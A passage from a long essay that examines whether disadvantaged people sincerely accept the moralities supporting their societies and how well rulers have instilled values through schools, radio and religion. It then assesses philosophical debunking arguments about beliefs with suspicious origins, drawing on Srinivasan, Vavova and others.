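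But private complaints do not always reject the morality that supports an order. Poor villagers who called a rich man stingy were appealing to the idea that the rich should be generous, which the rich also professed. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) similarly found that people of all ranks in the United States endorsed the system's ideals, but more as a description of how things should be than as praise for how they were. Low-status people were more likely to notice the gap between the two. Researchers who ask only about ideals can therefore mistake critics of the system for supporters.

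### Wanting less because less is available

People can also adjust to disadvantage by changing what they want. Jon Elster called the results adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. For Elster, this happens without the person noticing, unlike a Stoic's deliberate effort to learn to live with something. A girl whose village has no secondary school may sincerely tell an interviewer that she does not want to go to one.

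The economist Amartya Sen thought such cases make satisfaction a bad measure of how well people are doing. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only about one in forty widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Widows in Bengal were among the most deprived people in the country, so they probably weren't that much healthier than the widowers. They may have come to expect poor health, or thought it improper to complain.

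An adaptive preference differs from a moral belief. A girl might not want to go to school and still think it unfair that her brother goes. But the two can support each other, because people who want little have less reason to ask whether they are getting their share. People can also settle for little without having adapted their preferences. A woman who eats after her husband may have decided that a warm dinner isn't worth a month of quarrels, and she may stop waiting if her sister offers her a room.

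### Telling acceptance from fear and resignation

Suppose 80% of the tenants in a district tell an interviewer that landlords deserve their wealth. If some of them are pretending, more privacy should change their answers. Researchers can use a list experiment, in which half of the tenants see three harmless statements and report only *how many* they agree with, while the other half see the same three plus the one about landlords. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.1, the difference of 0.5 means that about 50% of the tenants agree with the statement about landlords, and another 30% were probably pretending to agree. Nobody has to reveal an opinion about landlords, but the method needs large samples and cannot identify which tenants were pretending.

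*Social position and economic system justification in Canada* suggests that challenging the system has worse consequences for marginalised people than for privileged people, so some marginalised people may be "oppressed into acceptance". If so, ordinary surveys could overstate how far the poor accept the system, and Brandt's case against the strongest prediction would be even stronger.

What people say in private doesn't show whether they accept an arrangement or are resigned to it, since a resigned tenant has nothing to hide. Asking separately whether the arrangement is fair and whether it could change helps. In the 30-country study, people who thought that differences in power would be hard to change saw the system as *less* legitimate, even if they were low in status themselves. The study used only two questions to measure perceived stability, so the measure is rough, but the result goes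 against the idea that people come to approve of whatever they cannot escape.

Adaptive preferences are harder to detect, because the person is sincere in private too. The best evidence is whether people's preferences change when their options do. If a secondary school opens and girls who never wanted to attend one soon enrol, they probably lacked interest because there was no school. But they may have enrolled because they learned more about what school is like, so researchers would want to know whether girls who were already well informed also changed their minds.

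Psychologists have also used timed tests of association, which are difficult to fake. *Moderators of intergroup evaluation in disadvantaged groups*, a study of 715,721 online participants in 14 nations, found that members of disadvantaged groups tended to favour the advantaged group on these tests. This is some of the better evidence for Jost and Banaji's original observation. But the tests show only that people absorb their society's rankings, not that they endorse them. A person can associate wealth with good things because films and advertisements do, and still think that the rich should pay more tax.

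### Protecting power without being believed

A norm can protect the powerful even if most of the people it harms reject it. The people who enforce it do need to accept it, such as the bailiff who carries out evictions and the magistrate who signs the orders. If they think evicting a widow is shameful, the landlord will have trouble removing her, however deferential his tenants are. And as long as tenants who doubt the norm keep quiet, each may expect to be alone if he refuses to pay rent.

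A social order may be much less stable than it looks if people comply only because they are afraid to resist alone. A tenant who pays rent for that reason may stop the same week he learns that his neighbours think it is unjust, while a tenant who thinks the rent is just will keep paying.

Some acceptance is sincere, though. The surveys suggest that many disadvantaged people today accept a good part of the morality that supports their society, though usually a little less of it than more advantaged people do. Their agreement alone doesn't show that power produced it.

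## Have rulers managed to instil the values they wanted?

A value-shaping technology is any means of deliberately changing what many people value. Rulers have long used schools and official religion to do this, and have used broadcasting for about a century. When a new textbook reaches one province before another, or a radio signal reaches one town and not the next, researchers can test how well these methods work by comparing people who got the message with similar people who didn't.

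### What rulers wanted from schools

For most of European history, families and churches educated children, and central governments took little part. Rulers then built national systems of primary schools, often before they needed to win poor people's votes. Most children in Western Europe and Latin America were already in primary school when their countries became democracies.

Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues that many governments expanded primary schooling to make people obedient. In her account, mass violence against the state made elites anxious about the moral character of the poor and doubtful that force or concessions alone would keep order. Primary schooling tended to expand after civil wars in both Europe and Latin America. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government built schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan argues that it meant these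 schools to teach respect for authority, not to serve as a concession.

Schools relied on routine as much as on lessons to shape children's behaviour. In UC San Diego Today's *education systems were first designed to suppress dissent*, Paglayan says politicians expected children to learn good conduct by sitting still, following timetables and marching silently from room to room. Rulers also worried about teaching too much. Econlib's *Obedience School*, a review of Paglayan's later book, quotes a passage about a Prussian king who feared that educated peasants would reject their place and move to the cities. His advisers proposed separate curricula, so that a village education would be of no use for getting a job in town.

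The United States fits this account badly. A reviewer points out in Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* that almost all white men there could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public schools began. The country never had a national curriculum, and its Civil War did not lead to the centralized school-building that Paglayan found elsewhere. Southern states did start school systems after the war, but under pressure from newly enfranchised Black voters, who wanted schools for their own reasons. Another reviewer, in the Cato Institute's *Raised to Obey*, finds the historical evidence powerful but thinks Paglayan blames indoctrination for too much of what happens in classrooms today.

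Governments also wanted literate soldiers and skilled workers, and a government that has just won a civil war may find it easier to build schools, as well as roads and tax offices. Paglayan's evidence is best on what nineteenth-century rulers hoped for, and much weaker on whether the children became obedient.

### New textbooks in China

China provides unusually good evidence on how a curriculum affects students' attitudes. Between 2004 and 2010, its provinces introduced new high-school textbooks in different years, and government documents stated the attitudes the books were meant to encourage. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this timing to separate the effect of the textbooks from differences between provinces and between age groups. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had used the new books while others of nearly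 the same age had used the old ones.

Students who had used the new books had a more favourable view of how China is governed, held different views of democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The government wanted these changes. The evidence on students' behaviour was mixed.

Students at Peking University had done extremely well in entrance exams that tested the new material, so they had probably learned it better than most. All the students had some reason to be careful in their answers, but those who had used the new books may have known better which answers the authorities like. The students were also only a few years out of school, so the study can't show whether the effects lasted.

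### Nazi schools and Nazi radio

Evidence from Germany covers a much longer period. The Nazi regime taught racial hatred throughout the school curriculum and made membership of the Hitler Youth compulsory. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for traces of this teaching in surveys of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, conducted in 1996 and 2006. They classed respondents as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

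About 4% of the whole sample met this standard, compared with about 10% of people born in the 1930s. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimated that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. The difference remained after half a century of democracy, in a country where admitting to such views could be embarrassing.

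People born in the 1920s were also unusually hostile to Jews on average, but the men among them were no more likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the most fanatical young men had joined the Waffen-SS and died in the war. In support of this, they found that fewer men of that generation survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

Where antisemitic parties had won no votes between 1890 and 1912, the share of committed antisemites was about 4 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s. This difference grew by about 4 points for every 10 points of the vote that these parties had won. Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat, which could have embittered them regardless of what they were taught, but these hardships would not easily explain why the effect depended on local politics before the First World War. Nazi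 teaching therefore seems to have worked even where there had been little organised antisemitism, but much better where parents and neighbours were likely to agree with it.

The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head did not predict where the effect was larger. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth groups were probably responsible. They infer this by elimination, since every German child had to attend school, which left no group without Nazi teachers for comparison.

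Radio influenced how German adults voted during the Nazis' rise to power. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with better and worse access to radio. Before 1933, the Weimar government broadcast news favourable to itself, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear these broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor and his government took control of the broadcasts, radio helped the Nazis in the last competitive election.

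Later, antisemitic broadcasts led more people to denounce or attack Jews in places with a history of antisemitism. The broadcasts had the opposite effect in places with little such history. Broadcasting alone did not instil the regime's values in people who disliked them. This is consistent with Voigtländer and Voth's finding about radio, because they measured what people who had been children at the time believed decades later.

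### Forty years of communism

East Germany's government ran the schools, youth organisations and nearly all workplaces for forty years. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, used surveys from 1997 and 2002 to test whether this had changed what East Germans expected from government. In 1997, East Germans were 15–18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that the state should be mainly responsible for supporting groups such as the sick, the old and the unemployed. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

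Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected East and West Germans to agree within 20 to 40 years. By 2017, the gap in their support for state help had narrowed by 4–12 points, depending on the group needing it. Most of the change after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones, and individuals' views on average hardly moved closer together. The gap also narrowed partly because West Germans had come to want more from the state. People born after reunification still tended to share the outlook of the side their parents came from, wherever they lived themselves.

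The two populations were never identical, however. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, found large differences from before the Nazis took power:

| Average across counties, 1924–25 | Future West Germany | Future East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar workers, share of labour force | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties | 25.4% | 40.6% |
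| Protestants, share of population | 49% | 91% |

About a fifth of East Germans also moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and people who disliked a powerful state were presumably more likely to leave. So some of the gap would probably exist even if the East had never been communist. The gap was larger among people who had lived under communism longer, which suggests that communism had a real effect, but it is hard to say how large that effect was.

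The gap does not show that propaganda worked, either. According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accept that people may just have become used to a state that did a great deal for them. Someone who relied on the state for work, housing and childcare might expect it to support her in old age too, even if lessons on Marx had never persuaded her.

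Whatever its cause, this outlook did not keep the party that had tried to teach it in power. In the free election of March 1990, East Germany's former ruling party won about 16% of the vote. Communist governments across Eastern Europe had fallen the year before, after controlling schools and newspapers for four decades. The Soviet government, which had controlled them for seven decades, fell soon afterwards. Timur Kuran argued that these revolutions happened quickly because people had hidden their real views, which he called preference falsification, and joined in once they saw others protesting.

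These regimes instilled, or at least preserved, some of the values they wanted, but they failed to convince people that the party deserved to rule. A government that wants to stay in power needs people to believe in its right to rule more than it needs them to share its values.

### Official religion and official atheism

Rulers imposed religions long before they ran schools. From 1555, most German princes could choose whether their territory would be Lutheran or Catholic, and subjects who disagreed were expected to leave. Nearly four centuries later, where Protestants and Catholics lived in Germany still largely reflected those choices. English rulers also established a Protestant church in Ireland in the 16th century, and later penalised Catholics in property, politics and education. But most of the Irish remained Catholic, and their religion became a mark of opposition to English rule.

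Soviet governments tried to get rid of religion by closing churches and teaching atheism. According to surveys that the Pew Research Center analysed in 2014, the share of Russians who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008. The share who went to church at least once a month rose only from 2% to 7%. The campaign seems to have stopped most people from going to church regularly without ending their attachment to the Church, although some of the new Orthodox may mainly have been expressing patriotism.

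Belonging to a church is also different from holding its moral views. A prince could get people to attend church without learning what they thought about usury or obedience.

Compulsory high school courses on Colombia's 1991 constitution, which put all faiths on an equal legal footing, had no visible effect on religion. *Institutions, Education, and Religious Change* (2026) compares people young enough to have taken the courses with older people, and those who attended high school with those who did not. Among 8,209 people surveyed between 2015 and 2021, the courses made no significant difference to religious attendance and barely changed people's positions on a ten-point left–right scale. A course on the constitution is a much weaker intervention than a whole curriculum, and reducing attendance may not have been its purpose.

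### Backlash

Teaching can also push people away from the values it was meant to instil. When the United States entered the First World War, many states restricted foreign languages in schools, hoping to make immigrants' children more American. Ohio and Indiana specifically banned German. In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) compared the children of German immigrants near the borders of these states with similar children in Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. She also compared children who were at school during the bans with those who had already left.

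The bans seem to have made the children more German. Those affected were 7–9 percentage points less likely to volunteer for the American army in the Second World War and 6–9 points more likely to marry other German-Americans. They also gave their own children more distinctively German names, a difference equivalent to choosing Adelbert over Ted. The marriage result is less certain than the others, because *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration*, by the economist Warren, describes the same research but reports a difference of only about 1 point on a base of 40%.

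Fouka attributes the backlash to parents, who responded by teaching more German culture at home and at church. The backlash was larger in counties with more Lutherans, who had run many of the German-speaking schools. It was also larger where there were few Germans, perhaps because parents there could not rely on neighbours to pass the culture on. Children with only one German parent showed a weaker backlash or none. American Catholics had earlier responded in a more organised way to public schools that were Protestant in practice. They built their own schools, which taught over 12% of the country's schoolchildren at their peak in the 1960s.

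Such laws do not usually cause a backlash, however. Warren also summarises a study of immigrant children from all non-English-speaking backgrounds, in which Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer found that English-only laws made little difference on average to schooling, fluency in English or military service. Most of these children were becoming American quickly without the laws.

Fouka collected evidence from other countries in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (2023). Schools helped turn French peasants into Frenchmen in the nineteenth century, but Prussia's attempt to make its Polish subjects German and Turkey's secularisation of schooling both provoked resistance. She lists Catalonia as a success because an earlier study found that teaching in Catalan strengthened Catalan identity, but *Bilingual Education and Identity* could not reliably reproduce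 that finding. It reports that the language reform made people from non-Catalan backgrounds slightly less likely to identify as only Catalan and less likely to support independence.

Most of these policies aimed to change people's national identity, so they are only indirect evidence about moral views. But the same process could easily affect moral teaching. For example, a tenant who resents the landlord's school may make a point of telling his children how the landlord really treated the widow next door.

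### Age, monopoly and fit

Rulers have usually concentrated on young children, and the German results suggest that this can work. The youngest people in Voigtländer and Voth's 1930s group were six when the war ended. But the study found that average hostility to Jews was about as high among people born in the 1920s, many of whom were teenagers under the Nazis. The Chinese students were also older, in high school. Starting early may help because it allows more years of teaching, and nobody has properly separated the effect of starting young from the effect of being taught for longer.

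Children are also easier to influence when nobody contradicts the teacher. Alfons Heck, who rose to a high rank in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that his generation "never had a chance unless our parents were brave enough to resist the tide". German-American parents could resist at much less risk. They had churches and Sunday schools, and in 1923 the Supreme Court struck down the restrictions on private schools.

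A complete media monopoly is not always in a ruler's interest. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not receive it. In 2009, the political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference to find that young people who could watch Western programmes were more satisfied with life under communism and with the regime. They suggested that viewers mostly watched for entertainment, which made life in East Germany less dreary.

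Of the three conditions, agreement with what people already believe is the best supported, since it appears in the studies of both Nazi schools and Nazi radio. It also means that a government will find it easier to intensify a prejudice or defend a familiar hierarchy than to persuade people of something new. That favours established powers over reformers, including reformers who have just seized the government.

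Fouka adds that schools are more likely to succeed when their goals are attainable, when people gain a lot by adopting the majority's identity, and when the state enforces its rules strictly. A village boy in Brittany who learned French, for example, could become a postman. In cases like this, some of what looks like indoctrination is self-interest, and it may disappear when the rewards end.

How long instilled values last probably depends on whether parents and neighbours pass them on. Voigtländer and Voth found that in towns where Nazi teaching had been most effective, even people born after 1975 were more antisemitic than the town's earlier history would predict. Schools no longer taught Nazi racial theory by then, so parents and neighbours had presumably passed on some of what they had learned. This is also how a norm outlives the schools that spread it in the simple model of copying.

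### Schools and broadcasts that weakened a hierarchy

The Prussian king's fear of educated peasants was reasonable, because a school that teaches obedience usually also teaches reading. In Kenya, a lottery assigned a scholarship programme to some primary schools but not others. The programme improved girls' test scores and kept more of them in school. Willa Friedman and her colleagues found in 2011 that young women from these schools knew more about politics, were less willing to accept political authority, and were less likely to think that a husband may beat his wife. Fouka notes that the curriculum was meant to promote national unity, but extra schooling, if anything, strengthened tribal identities.

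Broadcasting can also change values when broadcasters have other aims. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed Indian villages as cable television arrived in the early 2000s. Women in villages that got cable became less accepting of domestic violence and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. The channels were mainly trying to attract viewers, and many of their popular serials happened to show urban women who had more independence than most villagers.

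A change in beliefs doesn't always threaten the people in power. The young Kenyan women did not become more likely to vote or take part in their communities. In Zimbabwe, Kevin Croke and his colleagues found that people with more schooling were more critical of the authoritarian government but took less part in politics. They seem to have stayed away deliberately because they thought elections under that government were not worth their time.

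## Does a suspicious origin give a reason to doubt a moral belief?

People often stop trusting a belief when they learn where it came from. The early Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that people give their gods human bodies, and that horses would paint gods like horses if they had hands. Srinivasan points out in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* that the gods might look human whatever made the Greeks think so, even though Xenophanes' remark can seem to discredit Greek religion.

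### The genetic fallacy

Someone who concludes that a belief is false because of how it arose commits the genetic fallacy, a term the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced in 1934. A belief's history is normally compatible with its being either true or false, although a belief acquired from an all-knowing being who always lied would have to be false.

Powerful people can also commit the fallacy of rejecting a theory because of its origin. The Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including those of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who lost his post in Berlin and went to Istanbul. There he wrote a book arguing that where a theory came from and whether it is well supported are separate questions. Srinivasan thinks Reichenbach drew this distinction partly to answer the Nazis.

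The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by its origin. But a belief's origin can still affect how confident anyone should be in it. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) imagines a reader who trusts a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any distant planets. The events might have happened by an amazing coincidence, but the reader no longer has any reason to think they did.

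### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses its support because what caused it has no connection with whether it is true. When the cause is power, the argument has three premises:

1. Powerful people caused others to hold the belief.
2. They would have done so whether or not the belief was correct, so their power does not track moral truth.
3. A belief that came about in this way lacks support.

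A suspicious origin can show that a moral belief lacks support. For example, tenants may believe they owe their landlords gratitude because the landlords paid for the schools and chapels that taught this. If the landlords would have paid for the same lesson even if they deserved no gratitude, then the lesson gives the tenants no reason to believe it.

Whether power explains a moral norm is a question for historians. Power may explain how the norm began but not why people hold it now. The townspeople, for example, condemn revenge killing because they have seen the harm feuds do.

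Power may also lead a society to true moral beliefs indirectly. Korman describes a similar reply to people who think that evolution debunks morality. Parents evolved to believe that they should feed their children because fed children survive, and survival is also part of what makes feeding them good. The same fact explains why the belief is common and why it is true, so it is no coincidence that the common belief is true. The king who preached against feuds is similar, since the killing that made feuds wrong also deprived him of taxpayers. A critic therefore has to show that the norm serves the powerful for reasons unrelated to its merits. This is much easier to show for a duty to be grateful for one's rent than for a ban on poisoning wells.

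Philosophers have argued most about the claim that moral beliefs with suspicious origins lack support. This claim can't rest on the principle that any belief with an accidental cause is unsupported. People know that Paris is the capital of France only because somebody taught them, and Srinivasan (2015) notes in *The Archimedean Urge* that this hardly undermines their knowledge. A more demanding principle is that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. But Srinivasan observes that nobody could then know that they are not a brain in a vat, because a brain in a vat would also believe that it wasn't one. The principle is also hard to apply to basic moral claims, because it requires asking what people would believe if slavery were acceptable and everything else about it stayed the same, which is hard to make sense of.

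### Srinivasan's objections

Srinivasan thinks the debunker's most promising principle is one that epistemologists call safety. Under this principle, a belief is knowledge only if the method that produced it could not easily have led to a false belief. Wishful thinking fails this test because a person who believes whatever is pleasant could easily have been wrong, even when they happen to be right. The villagers in the remote valley also seem to fail it, because they would have approved of feuds if the king had profited from them.

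It is hard to say what method someone used to form a moral belief. Srinivasan imagines a critic who dismisses her feminism as left-wing indoctrination and points out that a different education would have given her different views. She would reply that her method is to reflect on women's experiences, including her own, with the help of feminist theory, not to believe what she was taught, and that defenders of patriarchy rely on a false ideology. The critic will object that she can call her method better only by assuming that feminism is true. But the critic also assumes something by treating her reflection as mere indoctrination. Srinivasan concludes that there is no neutral way to settle what the method was.

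Historical evidence helps only a little. Provinces in China adopted new textbooks at different times, which let researchers show that the books changed students' views of their government. A critic could say the students believed whatever they read, while a defender could say they learned facts that the old books left out. The adoption dates can't settle which description is right, so someone would have to check the books' claims.

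Srinivasan also argues that debunking arguments may undermine their own premises. If accidents of history and culture make moral beliefs unjustified, they should do the same to beliefs about knowledge. One such belief is the safety principle, which she remarks that philosophers are much more likely to accept if they recently trained at Oxford. By the debunkers' own standard, then, nobody should believe the principle they rely on, so they can't give anyone a reason to accept their conclusion, even though it may still be true.

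The objection works well against people who distrust every belief with an accidental history. It is less damaging to a critic of power, who objects to a particular kind of cause, the influence of people who stand to gain from a belief. The safety principle did not spread because it served landlords, so a critic can distrust what landlords taught about rent and still trust epistemologists, at least on subjects where epistemologists have nothing to gain.

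### Genealogical luck

Even if a debunker can't prove that other people lack knowledge, those people face the uncomfortable question of why their own upbringing led them to the truth when so many others' did not. Srinivasan says that people who think they have knowledge that depends on their particular history must also think they have had good genealogical luck.

William Paley, an English clergyman who died in 1805, thought that living things must have had a designer. People born after Darwin can say without arrogance that they are luckier than Paley, because he would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. But Srinivasan doubts that arguments alone would persuade a sincere Catholic theologian that homosexuality is permissible. The theologian may be as intelligent and honest as she is, and may know all the same arguments. Her only reason for thinking that she is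 the lucky one is that homosexuality *is* permissible, which is what they disagree about.

Srinivasan still thinks she can know such things, but that is no comfort to people who have already lost confidence. A daughter who has begun to doubt that her father has everyone's best interests at heart can't reassure herself by reasoning that he does and that she was therefore lucky to have him as a teacher.

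Claims to genealogical luck have also helped to justify domination. Srinivasan is troubled when Western governments use them to justify spreading democracy with tanks and drones, but less so when Black women say that subjugation has taught them things about society that others miss. One reason for treating these cases differently doesn't depend on who is right about justice. A tenant may have lived through evictions that her landlord knows about only from his bailiff's reports. But her position gives her better evidence about how rents affect families than about who has a right to the land. Landlords can also claim special knowledge of their own, such as what it costs to drain a field.

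### Evidence of error

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) defends a more modest kind of debunking. She imagines volunteers who watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The researchers then reveal that hidden images in the video primed half of the volunteers to read the data this way, but won't say which half. A volunteer can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy does work, so how lucky that I wasn't primed!" A researcher could reasonably say this about herself, because although she might conceivably have been primed too, she has no evidence that she was, whereas the volunteer has learned that there is a 50% chance.

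Vavova concludes that people should lower their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. To assess this independently, they must set aside the disputed belief and their arguments for it. This standard is much less demanding than requiring everyone to prove independently that they are reliable, which nobody could do without relying on some belief. It also explains why having been taught that Paris is the capital of France is no reason to doubt it.

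A tenant can apply this principle without first deciding whether rents are just. He may know that the landlord dismissed a schoolmaster who criticised rents, and that every remaining teacher depends on the landlord for a house. Together these facts give him good reason to distrust what he learned at school, and neither presupposes anything about who deserves the land. He also doesn't need to settle what method he used to form his beliefs, and this partly answers Srinivasan.

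Vavova's principle gives no guidance when people have nothing independent to go on. She imagines someone whose every belief rests on a single conviction, so that setting it aside would leave them nothing to reason with. The principle does not require this person to revise the conviction. That is an advantage if the aim is to avoid scepticism about everything, but it means that the most thoroughly indoctrinated people may have the least reason, from their own point of view, to doubt what they learned.

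A belief can also be suspicious because it suits the person who holds it. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* gives the example of a billionaire who has studied the arguments and sincerely concluded that income tax is theft. The belief's convenience is some evidence that he reached it by motivated reasoning, so he should be less confident in it. A pattern of convenient beliefs is more suspicious. If a judge claims to follow only the plain meaning of statutes, one convenient reading might be chance, but thirty in a row would not be.

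Some philosophers reply that convenience is irrelevant, and that the billionaire should keep his belief if the arguments support it and drop it if they don't. Worsnip agrees that a perfect reasoner could follow this advice. But a real billionaire would check his arguments with the same bias that led him to accept them, and would nearly always find them sound. Philosophers may be no better at checking their own arguments. Another of Worsnip's examples is a religious philosopher who argues that the origins of a belief don't matter, which conveniently protects her faith.

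How suspicious we should be of a belief depends on how often self-interest produces beliefs of that kind. In the Swedish lottery study, big winners turned against taxes on wealth but hardly changed their minds about redistribution in general. We therefore have more reason to suspect a billionaire's view of wealth taxes than his view of redistribution, though lottery winners may not reason as people with business fortunes do.

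Worsnip's argument does not explain what is wrong with a tenant's belief in gratitude, because that belief is *inconvenient* for the tenant. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016) explain such cases better in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*. They describe Ernest, an invented minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. A radical aunt once got him interested in a feminist book, but his seminary teachers scolded him out of it. DiPaolo and Simpson count this kind of teaching as indoctrination. Its typical methods include discouraging questions, treating belief as a matter of loyalty, and teaching students to distrust anyone who disagrees.

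DiPaolo and Simpson think that indoctrination leads to false beliefs more often than true ones. They argue that everyone should accept this, since even a devout Christian will think that most indoctrinated people ended up with the wrong religion or politics. They compare learning that a belief came from indoctrination to learning that a surprising headline came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, which is a reason to think the story is probably false. The comparison is too strong for many moral beliefs, because a strict sect that teaches its children a false theology may also teach them not to steal or hit people. DiPaolo and Simpson say that if indoctrination turned out to be merely unreliable, rather than usually wrong, people should still become less confident in what it taught them, but the drop should be smaller.

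### Consensus as evidence

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the loss of support might be. Suppose that free inquiry, in which nobody controls what people hear, leads to consensus on 90% of sound norms and 10% of unsound ones. Out of 100 sound norms and 100 unsound ones, people would then agree on 90 sound norms and 10 unsound ones. Someone who thinks a norm is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and then learns that everyone accepts it, should therefore become 90% confident that it is sound.

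Now suppose there is an 80% chance that powerful people would have produced a consensus on the norm whether or not it was sound, and that free inquiry decides the other 20% of cases. Of the 100 sound norms, 80 gain agreement through power and 18 through inquiry, which makes 98. Of the 100 unsound norms, 80 gain agreement through power and 2 through inquiry, which makes 82. Confidence that the norm is sound should rise only to 98 in 180, or about 54%.

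| Chance that power would have produced consensus anyway | Consensus if the norm is sound | Consensus if it is unsound | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 97% |
| 40% | 94% | 46% | 67% | 89% |
| 80% | 98% | 82% | 54% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |

The last column is for someone who already had good arguments for the norm, apart from its popularity. This person remains 80% confident even if power was certain to produce a consensus. The suspicious origin removes the support that consensus would have given, but it does not refute the norm or weaken any other argument for it.

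A mere suspicion of interference also weakens the evidence that consensus provides. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that powerful people tried to influence opinion, and an 80% chance that they succeeded if they tried. The overall chance that they succeeded is then 40%, and consensus raises confidence in the belief from 50% to only 67%.

Consensus counts against a norm only if power favours unsound norms. Suppose that powerful people produce a consensus on 80% of unsound norms and prevent one on 80% of sound norms, with free inquiry deciding the rest. Of the 100 sound norms, only 18 now win agreement, compared with 82 of the 100 unsound ones, so learning that people agree on a norm should lower confidence that it is sound from 50% to 18%. Agreement might count against the duty of gratitude for rent in this way, but probably not against most of what a landlord's school teaches.

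The calculation may also overestimate how reliably free inquiry finds the truth. If open discussion led to consensus on 60% of sound norms and 40% of unsound ones, agreement would raise confidence in a norm only from 50% to 60%, and an 80% chance of interference would reduce that to 51%. People who think that moral discussion rarely finds the truth therefore have less confidence to lose when they learn about the influence of power.

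### What moral beliefs do

Srinivasan suggests that a genealogy, a history of how people came to think something, can be useful even if it doesn't show that anyone lacks knowledge. It can show what effects a belief or concept has, and whose power it helps to maintain. The historian Samuel Moyn, for example, has argued that talk of human rights spread from the 1970s partly because it helped to legitimate Western intervention abroad and didn't challenge global inequality. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough to change the world. Srinivasan thinks this objection misses Moyn's aim, which was to explain why this way of talking was so successful and to get people to stop treating human rights as the whole of global justice.

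Her main example is the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who argued in the 1980s that rape law was presented as neutral but reflected men's experience of sex. The law centred on penetration and was framed as if the typical rapist were a violent stranger, although most women who are raped know the man who did it. It also made guilt depend on what the man thought about the woman's consent. MacKinnon argued that this way of seeing rape made women easier to rape, and made being rapable part of what it meant socially to be a woman.

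Srinivasan uses the word "worldmaking" for changing the world by changing how people represent it. For example, campaigners who established the idea of marital rape named something that many people had thought impossible. She stresses that a new description has to win acceptance even from people who will lose from it, and that systems of domination can adapt to new vocabulary.

This approach avoids the problems about safety and self-defeat because it doesn't depend on a theory of knowledge. But knowing whom a belief serves does not settle whether to keep it. A man who learned that rape law served men might be content with that. Critics have asked MacKinnon what standard she can appeal to if male power has shaped every standard, and she seems to accept that feminism does not yet have an answer. Aytac and Rossi think that a critic of power can do without moral premises, but the political theorist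 Matt Sleat has objected to their view. Part of MacKinnon's case is less vulnerable because it concerns facts that anyone can check, such as whether a law is based on the mistaken assumption that rapists are usually strangers to their victims.

### When every value has a shameful past

Political and economic power also helped spread egalitarian norms. Merchants and factory owners promoted freedom and equality when they wanted to displace the aristocracy, and pressure from the British navy helped get other governments to give up the slave trade. If a connection with power is enough to discredit a norm, it also discredits the egalitarian values held by critics of hierarchy.

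Queloz and Cueni (2019), in *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking*, argue that Nietzsche saw that if shameful origins discredited values, they would discredit all values, including any that might replace Christian ones. He believed that anyone who looked hard enough would find cruelty and bloodshed behind everything people now call good. He also wrote that a morality could have grown out of an error without this affecting the question of its value. Many readers nonetheless think he tried to discredit Christian morality by exposing its resentful origins.

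According to Queloz and Cueni, Nietzsche was really attacking the assumption that valuable things must have pure origins. People used to satisfy this assumption by tracing their values to God. Those who stop believing in God but keep the assumption will conclude that nothing has value, and Nietzsche thought they should give up the assumption instead. They could then judge values by whether those values help people flourish. A value's history might still count against it by showing that the value does harm, but violence in that history would not be enough by itself.

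This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a norm because its history is ugly, but a weaker one to the debunking argument about power, which concerns whether people would have held the belief regardless of its merits. Tenants' agreement with a norm could be equally worthless as evidence whether the landlord who endowed their school was cruel or loved them.

Evolution threatens a wider range of moral beliefs, because natural selection favoured those that helped people leave descendants, whether or not they were true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that philosophers can't consistently use evolution to discredit only the moral views they dislike, because a parallel argument discredits all the others. He adds that such arguments assume there is objective moral truth. A critic of power can challenge some moral beliefs without challenging them all, since landlords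 had a stake in what people thought about rent but not in most other moral questions. People who doubt that there is objective moral truth can still use Geuss's test.

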